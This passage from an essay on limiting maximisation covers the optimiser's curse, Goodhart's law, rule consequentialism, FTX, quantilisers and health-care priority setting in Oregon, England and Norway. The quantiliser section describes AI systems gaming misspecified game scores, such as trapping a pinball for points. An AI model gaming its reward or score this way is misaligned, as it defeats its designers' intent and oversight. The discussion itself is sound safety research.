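The official who divides the unowned food can at best estimate how much wellbeing the monster gets from each unit. Anyone else who tries to do the most good also relies on estimates. Even a committed maximiser can therefore accept some restraint, because choosing the option with the highest estimated value can be a poor way to do the most good.

### The optimiser's curse

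Suppose the official measures how efficiently a hundred beings turn food into wellbeing, and that they are in fact all alike. Her measurements are unbiased, which means that the errors would average out to zero if she repeated each measurement many times. But she has very likely overrated the being with the highest measurement. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, she overrates it by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (the standard deviation measures the typical size of an error). She would think she had found a small utility monster and give it extra food, even though it would benefit no more from the food than the others would.

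*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The effect gets worse as the number of options grows, but more and more slowly.

| Options of equal true value | Average overrating of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2.0 |
| 100 | about 2.5 |

The last figure comes from a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). In that formula, the average for n options is roughly (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

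Overrating is worst when the options' true values are equal. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the one that looks best is the best 73 per cent of the time, and the average overrating falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction reports an error in their simulation.) Errors that affect every option alike also do less damage, because they don't move one option ahead of another.

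However, choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates never leads to underrating on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let B be the best-looking option and T the truly best one. B's estimate is at least as high as T's, and B's true value is no higher than T's, so

estimate of B − true value of B ≥ estimate of T − true value of T.

The right-hand side is zero on average, because T's estimate is unbiased. The left-hand side, which is how much we overrate the option we choose, is therefore at least zero on average.

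Bidders at auctions face a similar "winner's curse", in which the most optimistic bidder tends to win and then pays too much. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) mentions a 1969 sale of oil leases in Alaska, where the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what we would have expected before making it, which statisticians call a prior. If true values and errors both follow normal curves, the adjusted estimate is

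α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = 1/(1 + (σₑ/σₜ)²).

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors, and σₜ is the standard deviation of the true values among options of this kind. The official's hundred beings don't differ, so σₜ is zero, which makes α zero and shrinks every estimate to the same number.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), applies the formula to imaginary charitable programmes whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. For "grounded" programmes, the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8. For "speculative" ones, the standard deviation is 200, so α is 0.2. The adjusted estimate is therefore 200 lives for a grounded programme that seems to save 250, and 120 for a speculative one that seems to save 600.

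In thousands of simulated choices among 15 programmes of each kind, a speculative programme had the highest raw estimate 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest raw estimate, and choosing by the adjusted estimates saved even more.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and have the same prior, shrinking lowers the highest ones without changing their order. We should then expect less from the top option, but the curse gives us no reason to choose a different one. The order changes only when some estimates are less reliable than others. This seems relevant to utility monsters, because our estimates are least reliable for the minds least like ours. But α depends on the ratio of the two spreads, and digital minds may truly differ in their capacities far more than humans do, so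 uncertainty about them isn't enough to justify ignoring them.

After shrinking, a larger claim can even count for less than a smaller one. Suppose the prior mean is 0, σₜ is 100, and the standard deviation of the error always equals the estimate. An estimate of 100 then shrinks to 50, one of 1,000 to about 10, and one of 10,000 to about 1. Pascal would then have reason to refuse the mugger, but only because a normal prior gives enormous true values almost no probability. With a prior that gives them more, he could still have to hand over his wallet.

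The main practical difficulty is that we rarely observe true values, so we have to guess both spreads. Companies that run many similar experiments can estimate them from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this reduced the overrating of winning experiments at Meta. Someone comparing malaria treatment with research on the far future has no such set of past results. As titotal warns, a badly chosen correction could make the estimates worse.

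### When the measure stops tracking the good

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is a related warning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) summarises it as the claim that most measures of success stop being good measures when people use them as targets. The optimiser's curse can arise from random errors alone, without the choice of an option changing its value or its estimate. Goodhart's law also covers cases in which pursuing a measure breaks its connection with what we care about.

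*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of the law. In the table's examples, a hypothetical government distributes money according to a questionnaire about happiness.

| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck | The happiest-looking town happened to have cheerful respondents |
| Causal | Raising the score doesn't raise what it measured | Officials hand out chocolate just before people fill in the form |
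| Extremal | The score means something different outside the usual range | An engineered mind ticks the top box whatever happens to it |
| Adversarial | Others manipulate the score | People exaggerate how much they would gain from more money |

*Embedded Agency* suggests that these forms tend to appear in this order as people or machines optimise harder. Shrinking estimates corrects for the first form, but not automatically for the others, whose errors aren't random noise of a known size. The adversarial form is a particular problem for anyone willing to give resources to a utility monster, because every being that wants more resources then has a reason to pretend to be one.

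### Four ways to maximise indirectly

Utilitarians have long recognised that trying to maximise can backfire. A case from W. D. Ross, quoted in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, shows how they have responded. Keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would let you produce 1,001 for B. If these numbers are exact and nothing else is at stake, a maximiser must break the promise. Ross thought that only a much greater difference could justify breaking it.

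Henry Sidgwick thought people should generally follow common-sense morality, but that it could be right to break a rule in secret when doing so openly would set a bad example. He also thought utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet. His view leaves the utilitarian criterion of rightness unchanged, but limits maximisation as a guide for most people and as something to teach openly. Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", because it resembles colonial rule by an elite that hides its reasoning from everyone else. A utilitarian should also worry that secrecy excludes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

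In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level we follow simple principles, such as keeping promises. At the critical level we use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. An archangel with unlimited powers of thought could always think critically, and a "prole" who couldn't think critically at all would rely on intuition, but humans need both. Hare therefore limits when we should use utilitarian reasoning but keeps utility as the standard of what is right. The main objection is that people find it hard to feel bound by a promise while believing that promise-keeping is only a useful device. They may also be most tempted to switch to critical thinking when a principle is inconvenient.

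Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" (1984) tries to lead the life that does the most good, but doesn't aim at this in every decision. In Railton's example, Juan makes an extra trip to see his wife, who seems depressed, although the money could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. He goes because he loves her, but he would try to live differently if he thought that would do more good. Railton accepts that the trip may be wrong by the consequentialist criterion even if it comes from the best character Juan could have. This view limits both how people decide and what motivates them. Critics object that it makes Juan's love conditional on its usefulness. This is a real drawback, but most people would put some condition on what they do for love.

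Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism, set out in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), changes the criterion itself. An act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation grew up accepting it. Keeping the promise to A is right under this criterion, not just a sensible habit, because nobody could rely on people who had learned to break promises for tiny gains.

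One objection is that the theory collapses into act consequentialism. Whenever breaking a rule would do slightly more good, we could add an exception, until the rules required exactly what a maximiser would do. Hooker can answer that people can't learn endless exceptions, which would also destroy trust. The other main objection is that it is "rule worship" to follow a rule when you know that breaking it would do more good. Hooker replies that he accepts the theory because it fits our considered moral judgements better than its rivals do, not because he starts from a commitment to maximising the good. This makes his position consistent, but gives a committed maximiser no reason to adopt it.

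The first three views keep the maximising criterion, so they don't stop a real utility monster. Hooker's view does better, because it would be extremely hard to teach whole generations to sacrifice themselves. But if we judge codes by total wellbeing alone, a large enough gain to the monster would outweigh even that difficulty.

### Karnofsky's warning and the collapse of FTX

Indirect maximisers still need to know what they are trying to maximise. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, questions whether effective altruists do. He argues that maximising X means putting everything else aside for X, which is a terrible idea unless you are really sure that X is right. Effective altruists can't define or measure "the most good", and they disagree about what it is. Some think the future would be better the more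 people it contained and others think nearly the opposite, so the two groups would be enemies if both maximised without reservation.

The last part of maximising can be the most dangerous. Suppose X, the thing being maximised, and Y, everything else that might matter, each run from 0 to 1, and only combinations with X² + Y² ≤ 1 are possible. Someone who settles for 90 per cent of the greatest possible X can still have a Y of 0.44, but getting the last 10 per cent means giving up all of Y. The exact numbers depend on the shape of the curve, and if Y doesn't matter, a maximiser should accept the trade. The philosopher Toby Ord, another founder of effective altruism, drew a similar lesson in 2023 when he suggested aiming to do "most of the good" we can.

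Karnofsky also worried about honesty. Suppose 80 per cent of utilitarian effective altruists conclude that their theory supports keeping promises and telling the truth, while 20 per cent conclude that it doesn't. The minority could make the whole community unusually untrustworthy, which might weaken the majority's reasons for being honest. Karnofsky thought effective altruists mostly avoided such problems because they were moderate people, not because their core ideas protected them.

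An obvious answer is that a proper maximiser would take these dangers into account. Karnofsky replies that honesty is good partly for its own sake, and that getting more people to adopt a goal can be bad for that goal. Accepting the first reply requires a departure from utilitarianism, but the second is about what to teach, and a utilitarian can accept it for the same reasons as Sidgwick. One commenter on the essay thought that people were mostly under pressure not to maximise, since they want to be liked and to live normal lives.

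FTX collapsed about ten weeks after the essay appeared. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had accepted Cowen's double-or-nothing bet, was the best-known person to have made a fortune in order to give it away. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had encouraged him to do this, responded that effective altruists had long stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints. He pointed to his book *What We Owe the Future*, which says that naive calculations that justify causing harm for the greater good are almost never correct in practice. Karnofsky became more concerned about the dangers he had described, and said he would now write the reassuring part of his essay quite differently.

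MacAskill's claim about naive calculations is only about how people should make decisions, so it leaves open whether a successful fraud for a good cause would be right. But he also writes in his book that causing harm is plausibly wrong even when it leads to the best outcome, which amounts to a side constraint on maximising. Someone who thinks they calculate better than other people could see themselves as an exception to the first claim, but the side constraint would still apply to them.

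At Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023, Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he had considered this question. She said he didn't think utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing worked, and that he thought the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. Ellison was cooperating with the prosecution, and even if her account is accurate, it doesn't establish whether the theory led him to commit fraud or only gave him an excuse. It does suggest that knowing the usual utilitarian case for honesty isn't enough to make people honest.

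### When to reconsider a rule

Recent formal work tries to specify when a limited agent should follow a rule and when it should think again. *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* compares moral maxims to principles of chess. Good players usually try to control the centre of the board, but they give it up if they see a forced checkmate. They can do this without calculating everything before each move or using a principle with hundreds of exceptions.

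In the model, following the maxim is worth 0, and breaking it is equally likely to gain or lose 2N units. Thinking reveals which it would be, and the agent can still follow the maxim if breaking it would do harm. The value of thinking is therefore

½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N.

The agent should think only if N is greater than the effort of thinking. If thinking takes 5 units of effort, it is worthwhile when N is 100 but not when N is 1. For example, suppose a friend asks where their weapon is, and you would prefer them not to have it. Honesty is the default, but there is far more reason to consider lying if the friend has become ill and may hurt someone. This approach answers the charge of rule worship, because the agent breaks the maxim when the stakes are high and thinking supports doing so. It also avoids collapse, because minor choices don't call for detailed rules.

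However, this version assumes that thinking reveals the truth. Suppose someone considers breaking an important rule on 1,000 occasions, that doing so would be for the best on only 50 of them, and that her analysis is right 90 per cent of the time. If she acts on it, she will break the rule correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times. If each mistake does as much harm as each success does good, she would do better never to break the rule. Raising the stakes makes her losses larger, so high stakes alone are not a good reason to trust one's own reasoning. A perfectly rational agent would notice her error rate and keep the rule, but people tempted to break rules often think they are the exception.

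*Bounded Morality* models a different trade-off, between breadth and depth. Breadth is how many beings, and connections between them, an agent represents separately. Depth is how many steps ahead the agent traces consequences. The work of reasoning grows at least in proportion to breadth times depth, so someone who can do only a fixed amount of reasoning and doubles the breadth may be able to look only half as far ahead. Two people with identical values can therefore disagree because one considers more beings and the other considers later effects.

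The model measures a strategy by its "moral regret", which is how far it is expected to fall short of what an agent with unlimited resources would achieve. This measure can help us compare imperfect methods, but it assumes that the ideal is the right standard.

### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilisers limit how hard an agent maximises without requiring it to know where its estimates go wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed them for AI systems while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the idea. A quantiliser starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. If q is 1, it behaves like the person. As q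 approaches 0, it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that the person might take.

The main attraction is a guarantee about harm. Let D(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The top actions have a total ordinary probability of q, so their probabilities must be divided by q to add up to 1, and all other actions get zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) For every action, then,

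Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If h(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, we can multiply both sides by h(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

The left-hand side is the quantiliser's expected harm, so this harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level. That is at most ten times the ordinary level when q is 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q is 0.01.

Suppose a person ordinarily chooses among 1,000 actions with equal probability. One of them would destroy 10,000 units of value, but an error in the estimates gives it the highest score. Choosing in the ordinary way has an expected loss of 10 units. A maximiser picks the disastrous action and loses 10,000. A quantiliser with q at 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the disastrous one and an expected loss of 100.

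This protection usually means choosing an option with a lower score. If the scores follow a normal curve, a random choice from the top tenth averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a thousand options averages about 3.2. But when the scores are unreliable, part of that difference is overestimation from the optimiser's curse.

MIRI describes the method as a version of satisficing, and thinks it avoids one danger of ordinary satisficing, which is that an AI system told to achieve a good enough result might build a maximiser to do the job. A quantiliser would rarely do this if people rarely do. One of the method's acknowledged weaknesses is that it behaves poorly over repeated choices. If a disaster requires six particular actions in a row, a quantiliser with q at 0.1 could make each action ten times as likely, and the whole sequence a million times as likely.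 Ranking complete plans instead of single steps restores the original bound, but there may be far too many plans to compare.

Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee is also less useful when the score leaves out large benefits as well as harms. Across ordinary actions, great hidden benefits and harms may cancel out on average, yet the top-scoring actions might include only the harmful ones.

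Carey also tested quantilisers on three computer games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems trained to maximise the score did badly by the designer's standard in all three games, and the quantilisers did better. But compared with a system that imitated human players, a quantiliser was clearly better in only one game, and the quantilisers were somewhat worse in the other two. An author at Forethought, a research organisation, still describes how to train a quantiliser as an open problem.

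Unlike a threshold or a prerogative, a quantiliser's limit doesn't weaken as the utility monster's gains grow. If ordinary officials would give one being all the food in one decision out of 10,000, a quantiliser with q set to 0.01 would do so at most once in 100, however efficient the monster was. But the limit depends on what officials ordinarily do. If they almost never help insects or digital minds, a quantiliser will rarely help them either, even when they are in agony. And in a society that routinely sacrifices some people for others, the limit allows up to 1/q times as much harm as that society already does.

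## Limits on maximisation in health care and charity

Public bodies that divide a fixed budget can't measure how well people's lives go, so they maximise something simpler, which in health care is usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY, a year in worse health as a fraction of one, and being dead as zero. Researchers work out the fractions by asking people how good or bad various states of health would be. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of a group who live for 71.6 years on average, including 4.5 years with a disability (counted at 0.59 each) and 1.9 confined to bed (at 0.34), so their lives average 68.5 QALYs.

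Suppose that patients with a certain heart disease can expect five years at a quality of 0.6, which is 3 QALYs. A new drug would give them six years at 0.7, or 4.2 QALYs. It costs £36,000 more per patient than their current treatment, or £30,000 for each QALY gained. A £500 course of physiotherapy improves other patients' quality of life by 0.1 for six months, which is 0.05 QALYs at £10,000 per QALY. The extra £36,000 for one heart patient could instead pay for physiotherapy for 72 people, who would gain a total of 3.6 QALYs. A health service that aims to get the most QALYs for its money should pay for the physiotherapy first.

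The QALY limits maximisation by counting each year of life as at most one QALY, however much the patient enjoys it. This prevents anyone from claiming the whole budget by being exceptionally happy, although someone who could live for thousands of years still might. But tiny benefits to a great many people can outweigh one person's life, and this caused problems when a government first tried to rank every treatment by cost per QALY.

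### Oregon's priority list

In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It then refused a bone-marrow transplant to Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia. Baker (1999) recounts in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* that the public outcry led legislators to look for a more defensible way to choose. They decided to insure everyone below the federal poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as it could afford, starting from the top.

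The commission began with a formula:

cost per QALY = cost of treatment ÷ (improvement in quality of life × years it lasts).

*The Oregon Plan*, an Australian review by Haas and Hall from the early 1990s, describes where the numbers came from. Fifty-four panels of health professionals estimated how likely each outcome was with and without treatment. In a telephone survey, 1,001 Oregonians rated symptoms and disabilities from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 ("good health"). The commission applied the formula to about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment. In 1991, the physician David Hadorn discussed two of these pairs that show what went wrong.

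| Treatment | Cost | Improvement in quality | Years it lasts | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping an exposed tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | about $5,700 | 0.97 | 48 | 46.6 | $122 |

Oregon's commission released its draft ranking of treatments in 1990 and withdrew it almost at once. The draft ranked tooth capping slightly above an appendix operation because, although the operation saves a life, the same money would cap 150 teeth and produce 48 QALYs. DiPrete and Coffman report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the ranking conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner. Cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious diseases.

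Hadorn blamed the method of ranking treatments by cost per QALY, which he argued does not account for the strong duty people feel to save anyone whose life is in danger. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen had called this duty the rule of rescue. On this view, surgery that saves a life should rank above capping teeth, however many teeth are capped.

The data were also poor. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the 1990 list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found a rank correlation of −0.08, so the two orders were almost unrelated. The public may also have exaggerated how bad minor complaints are. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) describes a survey in which people rated life with a nearly harmless cyst on the hand at 92 out of 100 on average. Taken literally, that rating implies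 that sparing 13 people a cyst for a year does more good than giving one person an extra year of healthy life.

Better data could have moved tooth capping down the list. If capping improved quality of life by only 0.008, it would cost about $1,190 per QALY. But if it also became ten times cheaper, it would return to its old position, so Hadorn's objection doesn't depend on these numbers. Another physician, David Eddy, defended the method in an article that Baker summarises, arguing that a ranking would be pointless if it only confirmed what people already believed, and that some critics had forgotten about costs. His reply is a good answer to people who are merely surprised by the list, but not to someone who has considered the costs and still wants to save the patient with appendicitis first.

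The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and bring full recovery ranked first, followed by maternity care, and treatments that do little or nothing ranked last. The commission used effectiveness and cost only to rank treatments within a category, and the commissioners then moved individual items by hand. In 1991, the legislature voted to fund the first 587 of 709 items (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

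The categories are stricter than limited aggregation, which lets enough weaker claims outweigh a somewhat stronger one. Haas and Hall point out that, if the state followed the list strictly, everyone who needed heart surgery would get it before anyone got a new hip. If a heart operation costs $50,000, a hip replacement costs $10,000 and each produces 2 QALYs, every heart operation uses money that could have produced 10 QALYs, a net loss of 8. The commissioners could avoid the worst of these losses by moving items on the list, but they were then relying on their own judgement rather than the categories.

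Lawyers at the federal health department raised a different objection, that the telephone survey might reflect prejudice against disabled people, and they made the commission remove the survey's results. The same worry applies to QALYs generally. Saving someone who would live ten more years in full health yields 10 QALYs, but saving someone who would live just as long with a disability that reduces their quality of life to 0.6 yields only 6. Sen's disabled person loses out to the pleasure-wizard for a similar reason.

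Oregon still uses a list, which took effect in 1993. According to the State of Oregon's *Prioritized List Overview*, the list has 660 lines, and the state covers the first 469. The formula now multiplies a weight for each category by scores for factors such as suffering, lost years of healthy life and the effectiveness of treatment. Cost only breaks ties, so the ranking takes little account of how many people the same money could help elsewhere. In 2007, DiPrete and Coffman reported an actuary's estimate that the covered treatments cost about 90 per cent as much as the whole list would. The saving is small because many expensive treatments rank near the top.

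### England's threshold and severity weights

England kept the calculation of cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) but adjusted it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should fund, and compares their cost per QALY with a standard range. The range was £20,000 to £30,000 for about two decades, and rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026 after a government decision. The government has also given ministers a limited power to set the range.

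NICE has no absolute maximum for the cost per QALY of a medicine. Below £25,000, a committee normally recommends the medicine if it trusts the estimate. As the cost per QALY rises towards £35,000, the committee must also consider how certain the estimate is, any benefits that QALYs leave out and the effect on health inequalities. Above £35,000, the higher the cost per QALY, the stronger the case for the medicine has to be.

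The NICE threshold is meant to help the NHS maximise health, although a threshold can look like satisficing. With a fixed budget, paying for a new medicine means giving up other care. If the NHS gives up one QALY for every £25,000 it diverts, a medicine that costs less than £25,000 per QALY increases total health and a more expensive one reduces it. The threshold may be too high. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS could produce an extra QALY for about £13,000, in which case paying for a medicine at £25,000 per QALY loses nearly two QALYs for every one gained. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports the drug industry's estimate of how many people will gain from the new range. Whether total health rises also depends on how much other patients lose.

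NICE departs from maximisation when it gives extra weight to people with severe illnesses. It measures severity by how many fewer future QALYs patients can expect under existing treatment than other people of the same age and sex.

| Share of future QALYs lost | Number of future QALYs lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 85% | Less than 12 | 1 |
| At least 85% but less than 95% | At least 12 but less than 18 | 1.2 |
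| At least 95% | At least 18 | 1.7 |

If the two measures disagree, NICE uses the higher weight. It also discounts future years at 3.5 per cent a year, which can greatly reduce the calculated loss. In *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, Wailoo (2024) gives the example of patients aged 20 whose illness halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. Without the illness, they would live in full health until 80. They can therefore expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, a loss of 35. Wailoo leaves out discounting to keep the example simple, but with it the totals fall to about 12 and 25, and the loss to about 13. The weight is therefore 1.2, and a medicine for these patients that costs £30,000 per QALY is treated as if it cost £25,000.

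These weights resemble prioritarianism, but they never exceed 1.7, so a small benefit to someone in a terrible state can't outweigh a much larger one to someone else. NICE therefore avoids Pummer's priority monster. The weights also don't depend on past health, so someone who has been ill since childhood gets no more weight than someone who fell ill yesterday and has the same prospects.

Suppose a medicine costs £50,000 per QALY and qualifies for the weight of 1.7, so it is treated as costing about £29,400, which is within the range. If the NHS could have produced a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, other patients lose two QALYs for each one these patients gain. On Claxton's estimate, they lose nearly four. In its manual, NICE accepts that its committees may recommend medicines that reduce the population's total health, and says there is an ethical reason to value these patients' gains more. NICE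 has tried to limit the overall loss. In a board paper, it found that the average weight since the change was very similar to the average under the previous rule, which favoured life-extending treatments for people close to death.

NICE makes an exception for treatments of a few very rare diseases, accepting up to £100,000 per QALY and giving more weight to larger gains. The weight is 1 if each patient gains 10 QALYs or fewer, and it rises in equal steps to 3 for a gain of 30 or more. One patient who gains 30 QALYs counts for 90, while 30 patients who gain one each count for 30. Like limited aggregation, this weighting protects large benefits to individuals from being outweighed by many small ones, but it applies regardless of how badly off the patient is. Without the cap of 3, it would also help a utility monster. The weighting raises the maximum to £300,000 per QALY, which could have produced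 12 QALYs at £25,000 each.

### Norway's criteria

In 2016, Norway's parliament approved three criteria for setting priorities in health care: how much a treatment helps, what resources it uses and how severe the condition is. As in England, treatments for more severe conditions are allowed to cost more per QALY. But for decisions about groups of patients, Norway measures severity only by how many healthy future years the patients lose. It does not discount those years or consider what share of the patients' future they make up.

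In 2015, a government working group proposed weights that rose from 1 for a loss of fewer than four QALYs to 3 for a loss of at least 20. The government supported giving more weight to severity but did not adopt a fixed table of weights. Comparing Wailoo's 20-year-olds with a group of very old patients shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Patients | England's weight | Weight proposed in Norway |
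|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, losing 35 of 60 future QALYs | 1.2 | 3 |
| Aged 88, losing 3.9 of 4 future QALYs | 1.7 | 1 |

Both systems favour the worse off but define them differently. Norway's definition is closer to prioritarianism about whole lives, since the younger patients will have had far fewer healthy years by the time they die. An earlier Norwegian commission proposed also counting past ill health, but critics objected that this would disadvantage the old. Norway can also give up more health overall than England. With a weight of 3, it could give up almost three QALYs elsewhere to gain one for the younger patients.

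### What people choose in surveys

Hadorn and the philosophers who discuss cases like Scanlon's rely on claims about what most people think, which surveys can test. In one of Baron and Ubel's experiments, 70 people recruited online rated 16 treatments, from removing warts to emergency care for a heart attack, by how much good they did compared with preventing a death. Participants saw the cost of each treatment and how many people a million dollars would treat.

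The number of people a treatment could help had little effect on its rating. When a treatment cost ten times as much, so that the same money would help only a tenth as many people, its rating fell by about 2.5 points out of 100. This could mean that people don't think many small benefits add up to much. However, the question was about the good a treatment does at a given cost, and some people may have rated only the benefit to one patient.

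Baron and Ubel then showed people a list based on their own ratings and asked whether any treatments were in the wrong place. Twenty-three of the 70 participants changed nothing. The others tended to move expensive treatments up, although the average correlation between cost and moving up was only 0.11. Baron and Ubel suggest that people looking at a finished list concentrate on whatever seems most important, which here is the benefit to each patient. This might explain part of the reaction to Oregon's list without appealing to a rule of rescue, but the effect seems too weak to explain all of it.

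In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues tested whether people would accept fewer lives saved in return for equal treatment. They asked people to choose a screening test for colon cancer on a fixed budget. A cheap test could reach everyone and save 1,000 lives, while a better one could reach only half of the population but save 1,100. Among 568 prospective jurors, 56 per cent chose the cheap test, as did 53 per cent of 74 medical ethicists and 41 per cent of 73 experts in medical decision-making. In a later experiment, the preference for the cheap test weakened when it couldn't reach everyone either, so people seem to have cared more about leaving nobody out than about equality in general.

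The best evidence on severity comes from *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*, a survey of the public with 990 complete responses. It used a "person trade-off", in which respondents judge how many patients in one group would have to benefit for that to be as good as helping a certain number in another. Someone who thinks helping 20 mildly ill patients is as good as giving the same benefit to 10 severely ill ones gives the severely ill a weight of 2.

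The value people placed on a QALY rose with severity until patients were losing about 65 per cent of their future health, then levelled off. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, a conference paper on the same survey, reports that on average people would call a condition "severe" at a loss of about 50 per cent and "very severe" at about 65 per cent. NICE's weights start at losses of 85 and 95 per cent. According to OHE, a British health economics organisation, the drug industry's trade association paid for the research. Drug companies would benefit from more generous weights. NICE and the government have since commissioned a larger study that could lead to new weights.

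Surveys like these suggest that many people don't simply want the largest total, and that they support a limit on the extra weight given to severity. But the answers can depend on how researchers ask the question. Baron and Ubel describe a study in which most people preferred a road safety programme that would save 100 lives for $55 million to one that would save 30 for $12 million. When researchers asked similar people how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be as good as the cheaper one, people usually gave a number above 100, which implies that they thought the cheaper programme was better. The rule of rescue may not cover everyone who is dying. OHE notes that British surveys typically found no support for giving extra weight to treatment at the end of life.

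Even a stable majority could be wrong, as the worry about disabled people in Oregon shows. A public body still has reason to consider what people want, because it spends their money. Philosophers have more interest in why people answer as they do. If someone still puts the life-saving operation first after seeing exactly what other patients lose, that is better evidence against adding up benefits than a quick reaction to a list.

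### Splitting a charity's budget between moral outlooks

Charitable funders have a harder problem, because no measure like the QALY covers malaria, factory farming and the distant future. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky proposed "worldview diversification" for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. A funder using this approach divides its budget between several plausible moral outlooks and spends each part to do the most good according to one of them. Under one outlook, only people alive today might count, while under others animals might count as well or future generations might take priority.

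Suppose a funder with $100 million thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that hens matter so much that a dollar spent on them does 100 times as much good as a dollar spent on people, and a 90 per cent chance that hens hardly matter at all. Spending on hens then has about ten times the expected value, so a maximiser would give them the whole budget until the best opportunities ran out. On a view that counts insects, the stakes could be even larger. A funder that diversifies might instead give $10 million to hens and $90 million to people. The hens' share wouldn't grow if the estimate rose from 100 to a million, so this works like group prioritarianism with a logarithmic curve. But if the estimate of 100 is right, the $90 million spent on people does only a hundredth of the good it could have done for hens.

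Karnofsky's reasons were partly practical. Returns usually diminish within each field, and a funder that works in several fields learns about all of them. He also suggested that people with the different outlooks might agree to share the money if they could bargain before knowing who would find the best opportunities.

The researcher Nuño Sempere objected in 2023 that fixed budgets lead to inconsistent grants. Suppose $5,000 can either save one person's life this year or spare 50,000 hens from a year in a cage. Next year, the same amount will still save one life but will spare only 5,000 hens, because the easiest campaigns will be over. A funder that spends the same amounts on each cause in both years acts as if saving one life were worth sparing 50,000 hens this year and 5,000 the next, although its view of hens hasn't changed.

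This is wasteful as well as odd. The fund for people could give $5,000 to the fund for hens this year and get it back next year. It would save one fewer person this year and one more next year, and 45,000 more hens would avoid a year in a cage. One reply is to let the funds save, lend and trade with each other. Once they have made all such trades, their grants fit a single exchange rate between lives and hens, but that rate results from their bargaining and needn't match anyone's view of what a hen is worth.

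Someone who is confident about the right exchange rate will still think the split is a mistake. A defender can answer that diversification is for funders who aren't confident, and that the split is a compromise between outlooks, like a coalition government's programme that no party would have written alone. The result also depends on how the funder counts outlooks. If each outlook gets an equal share, a funder with one outlook for people and one for animals gives animals half its budget. Dividing the animal outlook into separate ones for hens, fish and insects would raise that to three quarters. Giving each outlook a share in proportion to its probability avoids this, because dividing an outlook also divides its probability.
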